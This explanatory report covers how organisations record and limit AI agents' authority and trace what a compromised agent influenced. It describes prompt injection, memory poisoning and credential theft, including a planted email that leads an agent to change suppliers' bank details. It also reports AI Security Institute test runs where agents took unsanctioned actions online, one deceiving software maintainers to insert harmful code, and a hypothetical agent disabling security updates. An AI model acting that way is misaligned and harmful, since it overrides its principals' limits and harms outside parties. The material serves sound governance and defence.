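# How organisations inventory and oversee the authority of AI agents, and establish what a compromised agent influenced

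## AI agents, and the difference between capability, permission and authority

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in several steps and change things outside the conversation. A chatbot can draft a letter for its user to send, while an agent with access to a mail system can also send the letter, read the reply and act on it. Organisations now use agents to approve payments, change records, write software and direct other agents, work previously done only by employees or by programs with fixed steps.

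Such work carries authority, just as a purchasing manager has authority to sign contracts up to some amount. An organisation that gives authority to software needs a record of that authority and a way to keep the software within it. It also needs a plan for when it discovers that an agent has been unreliable for, say, a week. Someone must then establish which payments, records and decisions the agent influenced during that week, including decisions people made because of something it produced. The closest existing model is what organisations do after a data breach, but that mainly involves finding out whose information outsiders obtained, not what an agent influenced. Both the record and the later reconstruction depend on distinguishing what an agent is able to do, what technical controls let it do, and what the organisation has decided it may do.

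### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that acts on that text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The program shows the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request to use one, the program carries out the request, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. A tool can be anything that software can call, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment function.

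In an invented example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent opens the attachment with one tool, looks up the matching purchase order with another, and compares the two. It then either approves the invoice in the accounts system or passes it to a person. The accounts system accepts the approval because the request includes a credential, which is a secret key or token that identifies the account making the request. The agent also has a memory, where it stores notes, such as that a certain supplier always bills in two instalments, and it consults them in later sessions. It can start a sub-agent, which is another agent that takes on part of the job, such as reading the figures off a forty-page statement. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for.

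Older accounting software also reads invoices and moves money, but its programmers fixed the steps in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its own. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call an agent "a subject that writes its own program". In their example, an agent can produce a report directly from approved records or send those records to an outside analysis service. An administrator who grants only the access that the outside service requires still grants too much, because the task doesn't require disclosing the records to anyone. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a full list of an agent's allowed operations as infeasible, and proposes reusing the access rules that an organisation already keeps for its people and documents.

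### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its principal can no longer trust it to act within its authority. An outside attacker is the obvious cause, but an agent can become compromised without one.

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may comply because it receives its developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A database engine, by contrast, processes commands and stored data differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. David C therefore thinks that engineers may never fully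 fix the weakness in language models, and advises them to limit what an agent could do once someone has exploited it. The invented invoice agent is constantly exposed, since outsiders write every invoice it reads.

Memory poisoning plants false or hostile content in what an agent stores and consults in later sessions. The model reads stored notes in the same run of text as everything else, so a planted note works much like an injected line, but with a delay. An invoice that the example agent read in March could leave a note about a supplier that alters an approval in May.

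Someone who steals an agent's credentials can act under its name even if the agent itself is working perfectly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, traces such thefts to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. It also describes faults that need no attacker. In one scenario, a small flaw in how agents hand work to one another causes partial failures, an agent fills the gaps with made-up output, and downstream agents accept that output as true.

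An agent can also exceed its authority through its own conduct, without an attack or a component failure. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts.

Another scenario in the guidance resembles the invented invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who gains control of one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action is taken under a trusted agent's identity. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Approving payments does not fit that description, but the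 agencies evidently expect organisations to use agents for it.

### Three sets of actions

The terms capability, permission and authority become more exact if each refers to a set of specific actions, such as approving a particular invoice from a particular supplier, for a given amount, on a given day.

- **Capability** is everything the agent is able to do in its actual surroundings, whether or not anyone intended it.
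- **Permission** is everything that technical controls, such as credentials and access rules, let it do.
- **Authority** is everything the organisation has decided it may do or decide on the organisation's behalf.

In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu point out that a system can perform a task accurately without having been granted the authority to do it. A system can also do damage while staying within its authority if someone defined that authority badly.

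The invented company's finance director has decided that the agent may approve invoices of up to €5,000 each and €50,000 a day in total. The administrator who set up the agent's account gave it a standard accounts role, and the credential for that role lets the agent approve invoices of any amount and edit suppliers' bank details. The three sets differ as follows.

| Action by the invented invoice agent | Capability | Permission | Authority |
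|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a €3,200 invoice that matches its purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve a €48,000 invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approve a €3,200 invoice after the credential has expired | No | No | Yes |
| Talk a clerk into releasing a payment that the system blocks for the agent | Yes | No | No |

On an ordinary day, the agent has no reason to touch bank details, so nobody notices that it has permission to do so without the authority. Once someone has stolen the credential, the €5,000 limit in the policy document doesn't stop them, and only the controls limit how much they can take. David C assesses the risk of prompt injection in the same way, by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invented company, the controls determine whether a thief could take at most €50,000 a day or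 everything in the account.

When an agent is authorised to do a task but lacks the permission, the task fails and people notice. A supplier telephones or someone raises a ticket, and an administrator widens the agent's access. Excess permission generates no tickets, so routine maintenance tends to add permissions and seldom removes them. This may be part of the reason why Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, judge over-permissioning to be the most common failure in setting the bounds of authority.

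An agent's capability exceeds its permission when it can do something the organisation's controls were supposed to prevent. It might find a password in a shared folder, exploit a software flaw, or persuade a person to do what it cannot do itself. Closing that gap is ordinary security engineering. The gap between permission and authority is harder to see because the controls are all working as configured.

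Authority also has more than one dimension. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats it as a ceiling that a principal declares, and defines what it means for one ceiling to sit under another. Authority A₁ is contained in A₂, written A₁ ⪯ A₂, when A₁ is no more permissive than A₂ in any dimension. It follows that every request q that satisfies A₁ also satisfies A₂:

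{q : q ⊨ A₁} ⊆ {q : q ⊨ A₂}

One grant of authority is not always wider or narrower than another. If the invented company raised its agent's limit to €8,000 but confined it to domestic suppliers, the agent would gain some authority and lose some. A single scale of access from low to high cannot record that change.

Employees also hold wider permissions than they use. Shajari observes that an employee who is able and formally entitled to do something may still hold back because the circumstances make it wrong or call for someone else's approval. Organisations have long tolerated loose permissions because they could rely on that restraint. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains why this approach works badly for software. Managers can question and sanction a colleague who approves a change, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned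 that responsibility. Colleagues usually signal when a task is beyond them, whereas current AI systems write almost as fluently when they lack good grounds as when they have them. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may also be able to steer it.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered the gap between permission and authority long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard account, describing an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in a directory called SYSX because it kept statistics about its own use there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write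 in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

Every check worked. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler holding rights from two sources, its own licence and whoever was running it. The licence was meant for writing statistics and the user's rights for writing debugging output, but the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents". (Hardy calls both kinds of right "authority"; this report calls them permissions.) Banning all debugging output to SYSX would also have been wrong, since someone with proper access to the directory might legitimately want output there. Whether a given write was within authority depended on whose behalf the compiler was acting on, which was not part of the access rule.

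Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with tokens that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a token for its statistics file, and users would pass it tokens for their own files. A user without a token for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Security engineers call such a token a "capability", an older sense of the word that does not mean ability.

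The confused deputy of 1988 could be fixed, but David C doubts that language models can be. He calls them "inherently confusable" because no mechanism inside the model separates the principal's words from a stranger's. Surapani and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which outside text uses the authority of the person who set the task. If a forged invoice led the invented agent to edit a supplier's bank details, the accounts system would receive a valid request from an account permitted to make it. Hardy's kind of remedy still helps, because an agent that holds no token for bank details cannot edit them even when misled. But it does not prevent misuse of the tokens that the agent needs for its job.

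### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The compiler did what a user told it to do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents had exceeded their authority without anyone misleading them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test, run 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters developers normally use to block misuse.

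In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

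No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated the test from AISI's other systems. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) concludes that the agents' capability was broader than their intended authority, and contrasts this with failures of containment, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. AISI could open its own network to the internet, and in that sense it permitted the traffic. But it could not grant rights over other people's projects, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. An agent that works across organisations can therefore have its principal's permission and still lack the consent of whoever owns what it acts on.

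The agents crossed a boundary that the testers had assumed but not stated. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within its intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

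In 112 of the 122 runs, AISI did not identify agents acting to the limits of what they could do. This suggests that Bucci and Lu, like many who write about agents, overstate the case when they hold that systems do so where controls are missing. Presumably the agents' training restrained them most of the time. Test conditions were unusually permissive, so the rate is a poor guide to how agents would behave in an accounts department. But this restraint failed in one run out of five on the hardest tasks, and no finance director would accept a control with that failure rate.

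### Whether authority is only permission poorly configured

A security engineer may reply that all of this describes bad configuration. If the invented company does not want its agent to approve a €48,000 invoice, it should issue a credential that only allows approvals up to €5,000, and the agent's permission would then match its authority.

Research on access control supports this reply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys mechanisms that track an agent's past actions, shared limits and withdrawn grants. With these, software can enforce even the ceiling of €50,000 a day, which depends on what the agent has already approved. Wei and Xiong define an agent's authority as a set of effects tied to a task: what it reads, what it discloses and to whom, what it changes, and what it spends. They prove, under stated assumptions, that checks at the point of effect can hold an agent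 to such a grant. They also show how the gap arises. A policy that allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice is implemented as a credential that allows it to send mail. The software then checks only that the credential is valid, so nothing enforces the original restriction. On this view, the limits on an agent's authority are lost during implementation, and better engineering can restore them.

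The reply is right about much of the gap. The invented agent's power to edit bank details is a configuration error, and the company should remove it today. But calling a permission misconfigured requires a statement, separate from the permission itself, of what the agent was supposed to do. Wei and Xiong's proofs take the grant as given, and their result about checks at the point of effect holds only if each tool's effects are described correctly. Somebody has to decide the grant and write it down before any of these mechanisms can enforce it.

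Purpose is harder to enforce. Suppose the invented company limits the agent's credential to €5,000 an invoice and €50,000 a day, and blocks access to bank details. A fraudster then submits convincing invoices of €4,900 for services the company never ordered or received, and the agent approves ten a day. Every approval obeys the rules, yet the company loses €49,000 a day. One could call each approval an honest mistake within the agent's authority rather than a step outside it, but either way the accounts system cannot distinguish it from a proper approval. Bucci and colleagues call this "the valid request made for an invalid reason". The company can require a delivery record for every invoice, but a record can exist even if nothing was delivered.

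*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) shows how much of this problem an auditor can solve. It uses the example of a hospital, where the law lets staff use patient records only for purposes such as treatment. A physician sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a special test. His purpose might be diagnosis or profit, and the transmission looks the same either way. An auditor who sees only behaviour can therefore never be sure of its purpose.

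The auditor can sometimes rule a purpose out, however. Tschantz and colleagues model the physician's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard description of choice under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward, which here measures how well an action serves the purpose. A plan σ assigns an action to each state, and its value starting from state q is

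V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q′ | q, σ(q)) V(σ, q′)

where r is the reward, t the probability of moving to the next state q′, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum runs over all possible next states. The auditor works out which plans have the highest value for the allowed purpose, leaving out plans with redundant steps. If none of those plans contains the physician's action, the action was not for that purpose and the auditor has found a violation. Sending the X-ray away when it already shows the diagnosis fails the test. If at least one of the best plans does contain the action, the question stays open.

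Tschantz and colleagues suggest that their method also suits financial rules, such as those on travel expenses. The asymmetry also applies to the hypothetical invoice agent, since approving a €4,900 invoice is consistent with a plan to pay either genuine debts or a fraudster. The method also assumes that the audited party plans rationally towards a purpose, which is doubtful for a malfunctioning agent.

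Some access systems handle purposes directly, but *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) observes that they usually treat a purpose as an identifier with no meaning attached. For example, an accounts system could require each request to carry the label "supplier payment", but an agent acting on a forged invoice would attach the same label.

Other conditions call for judgement. A finance director may tell the hypothetical agent to refer anything unusual to her, or to be careful with a supplier whose ownership has just changed. Engineers can approximate such instructions with thresholds and flags. Shajari goes further than most in making authority computable, but concedes that writing a requirement into a policy profile guarantees nothing if the system cannot reliably observe or enforce it. The company still has to write these conditions down, because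 after a compromise its staff will use them to judge the approvals that passed every technical check.

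## What an inventory of delegated authority records

An authority inventory is a maintained record of each agent, its owner, the decisions and actions the organisation has delegated to it, and their limits. Many organisations already have two records that look similar, a list of their agents and a list of each account's permissions. *AI agents are acting like employees* (Mountstephen, 2026), written by an executive of Okta, which sells identity software, urges companies to establish where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they may do. A list of agents shows where they are and a list of permissions shows what they can connect to, but neither shows what the organisation has decided they may do.

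Suppose the invented company's invoice agent approved a €48,000 invoice in October, and someone reviews the approval in December. The list of agents shows that the agent exists and works for the accounts department. The list of permissions shows that its account could approve invoices of any amount. With only these two lists, the reviewer would find nothing wrong. To recognise the breach, the reviewer also needs a record showing that the finance director had set a limit of €5,000 and that it already applied in October.

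### The fields of an entry

Most of the fields have precedents. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response division, advises companies to record a business owner for every online application they use, the types of data it handles, and all its connections to other systems. For each credential that links two applications, it recommends recording the storage location, the expiry date and the people with access.

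*Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026) proposes a record of an agent's authority. The record lists which actions the agent may take alone, which it must refer to a person, and which it may never take. It also holds the reasons for granting the authority, the supporting evidence, the plan for monitoring the agent, and every later change. Buiting developed the design in a master's thesis with a case study at the IT consultancy CGI Netherlands, where six practitioners answered a questionnaire about it. Buiting did not test the design on live agents, so it remains unproven. Dave Chatterjee's opinion article for INFORMS, *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), recommends sorting actions by their consequences and by how easily someone could reverse them.

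A full entry for the invented invoice agent could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, under a grant from the finance director |
| Purpose | To pay suppliers what the company owes for goods and services it ordered and received |
| Decisions granted | Approve an invoice that matches a purchase order and a delivery record |
| Decisions it must refer to a person | Any invoice above the limits or without a match; any invoice from a supplier whose ownership has just changed; anything unusual |
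| Decisions withheld | Adding suppliers, changing bank details, releasing blocked payments |
| Limits in money and volume | €5,000 an invoice; €50,000 and 40 invoices a day |
| Systems it can change | Invoice status in the accounts system; its own memory |
| Whether staff can undo its actions | They can withdraw an approval until the payment run at 4 p.m. After that, recovery depends on the bank and the recipient |
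| Who relies on its output | The treasury clerk, who plans cash from approved invoices; purchasing staff, who use its notes on suppliers in negotiations; the external auditor |
| Other agents it can direct | One sub-agent, which reads long statements and cannot approve anything |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews the grant |
| Version history | 12 January 2026: first grant, €2,000 an invoice. 1 June 2026: finance director raises the limit to €5,000. 16 November 2026: owner adds the sub-agent |

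The inventory also has a field for who relies on the agent's output, which access systems do not record. When a purchasing manager reads the agent's notes before a negotiation, the agent uses no permission and the accounts system logs nothing. But if the notes were false, the manager may have agreed to a bad price. After a compromise, investigators can use this field to draw up their first list of later decisions to check.

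Reviewers need the version history because they must judge each action by the limit in force that day. A €4,000 approval was a breach in May but not in July, and both would look proper if the company kept only the current entry. The purpose field is also needed, because an auditor can rule out a purpose only if someone has stated it.

Some entries will show that the company has granted authority it can't supervise. Buiting's design makes monitoring a condition of the authority, so if the company can't observe whether the agent stays within a limit, it should narrow the grant until it can. For the invented agent, "anything unusual" is the entry that is hard to supervise. The owner could ask for a weekly sample of approved invoices to see what the agent treats as usual.

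### Building the inventory

Departments often adopt agents without telling anyone, and no single search finds them all. Credentials are a good place to start, because an agent needs one to change almost anything in a company's systems. Mandiant recommends using automated tools to scan code, configuration files and cloud accounts for keys and tokens. This search will miss an agent that runs on an employee's computer and uses the employee's own login, because its actions look like the employee's.

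Network logs fill part of that gap. Most agents send text to a model on a provider's servers, and a company's logs can show which machines contact those servers, provided they identify individual machines. In one investigation Mandiant describes, all the traffic from one part of a client's network to the cloud appeared to come from a single address, so investigators could not isolate the machines they were looking for.

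Purchasing records and expense claims point to agents that run entirely on a supplier's servers and may leave little trace on the company's network. The hardest agents to find are those that came with software bought for another purpose or that a supplier added in an update, because nobody at the company decided to adopt them. INFORMS advises companies to ask every AI vendor what its systems can do on their own and what controls limit them. The inventory should also record the answers and name an owner inside the company as well as a contact at the vendor.

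An owner needs the authority to narrow or end the grant, and enough knowledge of the work to notice when it goes wrong. The administrator who created the invented agent's account lacks both. He can switch the account off, but he has no authority to decide how much the agent may approve, and he does not know which suppliers the company normally pays.

The last step is to compare the authority with the actual permissions, and the order of work matters here. If an administrator fills in the entry by copying the account's settings, the inventory will record every excess permission as intended. The finance director should therefore state the grant before anyone looks at the settings. With P for the set of permitted actions and A for the set of authorised ones, the company then works out two differences:

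P \ A = actions the controls permit without authority

A \ P = actions with authority that the controls block

For the invented agent, P \ A includes the oversized invoices and the changes to bank details. Such findings are common in practice. Mandiant found integrations that needed only to read logs but could also edit or delete stored files. The comparison should cover an agent's permissions as a whole because, as INFORMS points out, a tool added for one workflow becomes available to every task the agent handles.

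### What an agent registry records

Large software companies now sell registries that provide part of this inventory. Microsoft's registry, Agent 365, lists agents from Microsoft, its partners and the customer's own staff, and can scan some outside platforms for more. Microsoft describes a dashboard that flags agents that have no owner, pose serious security risks or are awaiting approval. Another page lists employees' devices that run OpenClaw, an agent program people install on their own machines. Microsoft presents this page as a way to find unsanctioned agents.

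Microsoft says administrators can see each agent's capabilities, data sources, custom actions and permissions. According to Semperis, an identity-security company, the registry holds an "agent card" listing skills and capabilities from the agent's manifest, a file that describes the agent to other software. The listed capabilities would not include everything the agent could do in practice, such as finding a password in a shared folder.

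The registry shows unpublished drafts only from Copilot Studio, one of several Microsoft tools for building agents. Administrators manage identities and permissions in a separate system, Entra, and according to Microsoft, agents without an Entra identity appear only in Agent 365. Software reaches Microsoft 365 data through an interface called Microsoft Graph, whose activity logs do not distinguish agents from other users of the interface. The logs list an agent's request as coming from an application or a user, and Microsoft tells administrators to combine them with sign-in records to identify the requests that came from agents. Anyone reconstructing an agent's activity would have to do this for every request.

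None of the listed details covers the finance director's €5,000 limit. For the invented agent, an administrator might see a custom action called "approve invoice", but not how much the agent may approve, whether staff can reverse an approval, or who uses the result to plan the company's cash. No software company could fill in these fields alone, because they depend on decisions made inside the customer's business. A registry is still a good foundation because it finds many of the agents, follows up when an owner is missing, and lets the company attach its own record of authority to each agent.

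### Ranking entries by the worst result

A company with forty agents can't examine them all equally closely, and the limit on a single action is a poor guide to which ones need the most attention. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* gives an example from Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the security company PromptHalo. An agent is allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 without review, so a customer who wants $500 asks for ten refunds of $50, each within the limit.

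A better measure is the most an agent could cost the company before anyone stopped it:

W = min(S, r × T)

Here S is everything of value the agent can reach, r is the most its permissions let it move per hour or day, and T is the longest it could take someone to notice and cut it off. The calculation uses permissions rather than written policy, because a thief can ignore the policy, and it counts only losses the company could not reverse.

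Suppose the invented company keeps €2 million in its payments account and compares payments with orders every Friday. A theft that began just after one check could continue for five working days before the next one, and disabling the credential might take another day. The company also has an agent that can issue 600 refunds an hour, each up to €50, with no daily limit. Nobody looks at these refunds between 6 p.m. and 10 a.m. Another agent keeps suppliers' addresses and bank details up to date.

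| Invented agent | Most it can move (r) | Time to stop it (T) | Worst loss (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, original credential | No limit | One payment run | €2,000,000 |
| Refund agent | €30,000 an hour | 16 hours | €480,000 |
| Invoice agent, credential narrowed to its authority | €50,000 a day | 6 working days | €300,000 |
| Supplier-records agent | Nothing | Not applicable | €0 |

Narrowing the invoice agent's credential removes €1.7 million of possible loss. The refund agent then has the largest possible loss on the list, although its limit per action is a hundredth of the invoice agent's. A daily ceiling of €2,000 on refunds would cost the company little and reduce the refund agent's possible loss to a few thousand euros.

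The measure leaves out how likely each loss is, which an insurer would want to know. But companies have little experience for estimating how often an agent will fail, and an attacker who gains control of one can pick its most damaging action. The measure also omits harms that have no price in euros, such as deleted medical records. For those, the sorting by consequence and reversibility that INFORMS recommends is cruder but less misleading than an invented sum of money.

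### Why single scores mislead

The supplier-records agent comes last in the table because it cannot move money. But suppose an attacker plants a false instruction in an email the agent reads, and the agent replaces the bank details of the company's regular suppliers with the attacker's account number. The invoice agent, working correctly, then approves genuine invoices for goods the company ordered and received, and the money goes to the attacker.

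The Friday check finds nothing, because every payment matches an invoice and an order. The company learns of the theft when suppliers complain that nobody has paid them, perhaps after 20 working days, and needs one more day to stop the payments. At €50,000 a day the loss reaches €1,050,000, more than three times the sum of the two agents' separate scores. Writing W(a, b) for the worst loss from two agents a and b together,

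W(a, b) can exceed W(a) + W(b)

because one agent can supply what the other lacks, or disable the check that would have stopped it. A company that gave only light scrutiny to agents scoring below €100,000 would have waved the supplier-records agent through.

Accountants have long split such tasks between two employees, so that a fraud needs both of them. This protection is weaker with agents, because the attacker in this example had to mislead only one, and the same planted text may well mislead both if they run on the same model.

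Forty agents form 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), too many to examine by hand. The inventory reduces how many need examining, because two agents can combine in this way only if one relies on something the other produces or changes. Three fields identify most of those pairs: the systems an agent can change, who relies on its output, and which agents it can direct. Microsoft offers a map of an organisation's agents that shows clusters and each agent's connections, which may help identify the technical links. The map would not show a link that runs through a person, such as a clerk who copies figures from one agent's report into another agent's task.

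### How many organisations have such a record

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell products for managing AI, and they measure inventories only indirectly. IBM surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 2026. The Next Web reports that 11% felt fully prepared for the agents they expected to deploy over the following year, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Executives may feel unprepared for many reasons, but an IT department that can't keep track of what teams deploy is unlikely to have a complete inventory.

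Mountstephen cites research by Okta, which found that 91% of organisations use AI agents and 10% have a clear strategy for managing them. Mountstephen also cites Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs and found that 22% of organisations treat agents as independent identities. Gravitee's figure is the most relevant here, because a company whose agents share accounts with people or other programs will struggle to tell which of them did what. Mountstephen does not say how many organisations either company surveyed or how they were chosen, and both companies benefit from alarming results.

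People who advise large companies give a similar account without numbers. In *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, Sharma (2026), a managing partner at the consultancy EY, writes that most enterprises know how many people have access to their financial systems, but few know how many agents do. INFORMS also reports that organisations frequently cannot produce a complete list of their agents. These accounts make it likely that most organisations lack even a full list, but they aren't enough to estimate a percentage. None of the surveys covered whether companies record what their agents may decide, and presumably fewer do so than have a list.

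### The theft of Drift's access tokens

An incident in August 2025 tested what companies knew about an agent they had bought. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on a company's website and passes promising ones to the sales team. To do this, it needs access to the company's other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift got that access through OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one service act in another without a password.

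Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub at times between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. With these tokens, they could steal data from customers' Salesforce systems without misleading the chatbot. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the advisory from Google's threat analysts, dates these thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords and keys that would open further systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

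Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Larsen and colleagues corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) lists Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens the attackers stole.

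Each customer therefore had to work out what its chat agent was connected to. The list could be long, since CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* counted 58 outside tools that Drift could work with. Larsen and colleagues directed customers to Drift's own settings page to find their connections. Unless a company kept its own inventory, it had no record to check that page against and had to rely on what the compromised product showed.

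Nobody has counted how many customers could answer. Google estimated that the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations. It kept that estimate on 28 August even though the scope had grown from one integration to all integrations, which suggests that the full extent was still unknown. At least one victim, the security company SpyCloud, was no longer a customer. Its *Salesloft Drift Incident* says that it had previously used Drift and cut off the token's access to its systems only after learning of the theft. CyberScoop reports that Mandiant had found a victim that may also have been a former customer. An expiry date in the inventory, tied to the end of the contract, would have prompted someone to revoke such a token earlier.

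The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account from a customer. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it, yet the token let the attackers list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and export the text of its customer support cases. A chat agent that passes on enquiries has no obvious need to export every support case, so an inventory entry stating Drift's purpose would have shown that it had more access than it needed.

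The attackers first logged in on 12 August, explored for several days, and carried out the main export on 17 August in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. It then disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, not only Drift, and replaced 104 of its own access tokens that it found in the stolen text. An alert at the first login would have left more than four days to act. Once the export began, T was far longer than the attackers needed, so the loss was S, everything of that kind the token could reach, and only a narrower token would have reduced it.

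## How authority passes from people to agents, and how it is withdrawn

Each token that the attackers took from Drift had given an outside agent part of a customer's authority. Such grants often form a delegation chain, in which authority passes from a person to an agent and from that agent to others. In the invented company, the finance director lets the head of accounts payable approve invoices, the head lets the invoice agent approve the smaller ones, and the agent lets a sub-agent read long statements.

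### Each grant can only narrow the one before it

Nobody in a chain should be able to pass on more authority than they hold. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this rule into a calculation. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) lists the resources someone may use, the types of action they may take, the classes of data they may handle, and the combinations of actions they may not carry out. When one party delegates to another, software outside the language model combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

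S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and the prohibitions from both apply. If the head of accounts payable in the invented example can't change bank details, no agent further down the chain can either, even if its role would otherwise allow it.

*Overlaying Governance* lists other limits that a grant can carry: conditions (such as use only inside the company network), expiry times, approval by several people, and a maximum delegation depth K. With K = 0 the recipient can't delegate, and with K = 1 it can delegate one level down. The invented invoice agent needs K = 1, so that it can use its sub-agent but the sub-agent can't delegate further. The framework also requires every chain of delegation to start with a person who has access to the resource, so an agent loses its access when that person does.

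Narrowing authority at each handover doesn't limit the total that agents can approve together, however. If the example agent passed its ceiling of €50,000 a day to two sub-agents, neither would hold more authority than the agent did, but together they could approve €100,000 a day. Muruaga's design adds a budget and gives each recipient a count of what the chain has already used. The proof covers only a single chain, though, so agents working in parallel still need a shared count.

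### Whose name goes in the record

An agent can sign in as its user, under its own identity, or with a token that names both. The choice determines what a reviewer can later learn about an agent's action, such as approving a €3,200 invoice.

| How the invented agent signs in | Name in the accounts log | What a reviewer can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| With the head's own account | Head of accounts payable | Whether she or the agent approved it |
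| With its own account | Invoice agent | For whom it acted |
| With a token naming both | Head of accounts payable, through the invoice agent | Whether she knew about this invoice |
| With an account that others also use | "Accounts" | Who approved it, and for whom |

*Overlaying Governance* rejects the first arrangement and holds that agents should never impersonate users. A separate account is probably enough for the invoice agent, because it has a single owner, who is listed in the authority inventory. It isn't enough for an assistant that works for forty employees with different rights. A token that names both the agent and the employee solves that problem, but it establishes only that the employee delegated the work. If a forged invoice misled the invoice agent, the log would still name the head of accounts payable.

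When several users share a credential, the log alone can't establish which of them acted. Suppose an invoice agent, a refund agent and two clerks all use the "accounts" login, and someone uses it to approve a €48,000 invoice. Network addresses or working hours might rule out the clerks, but if both agents run on one server, there may be no way to tell them apart. The company then has to treat every approval under that login as suspect, including those the clerks made properly. It also can't shut out one agent alone, because changing the password locks out all four users.

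A separate account for each agent does not by itself prove which software is using it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a production platform whose add-on agents presented valid credentials, although nothing verified the software running behind them. An add-on's name in the log therefore did not prove that it was the genuine add-on.

### How a delegated token works

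Most proposals for agents build on OAuth, the standard behind Drift's tokens. An extension called token exchange lets a token identify both a user and an agent. In the invented company, it would work as follows.

1. The head of accounts payable signs in, and the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, gives her session a token that names her.
2. The invoice agent sends the server this token with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token it can use in the accounts system.
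3. The server checks whether the agent may act for her. Her token can include a field, "may_act", that restricts who may do so.
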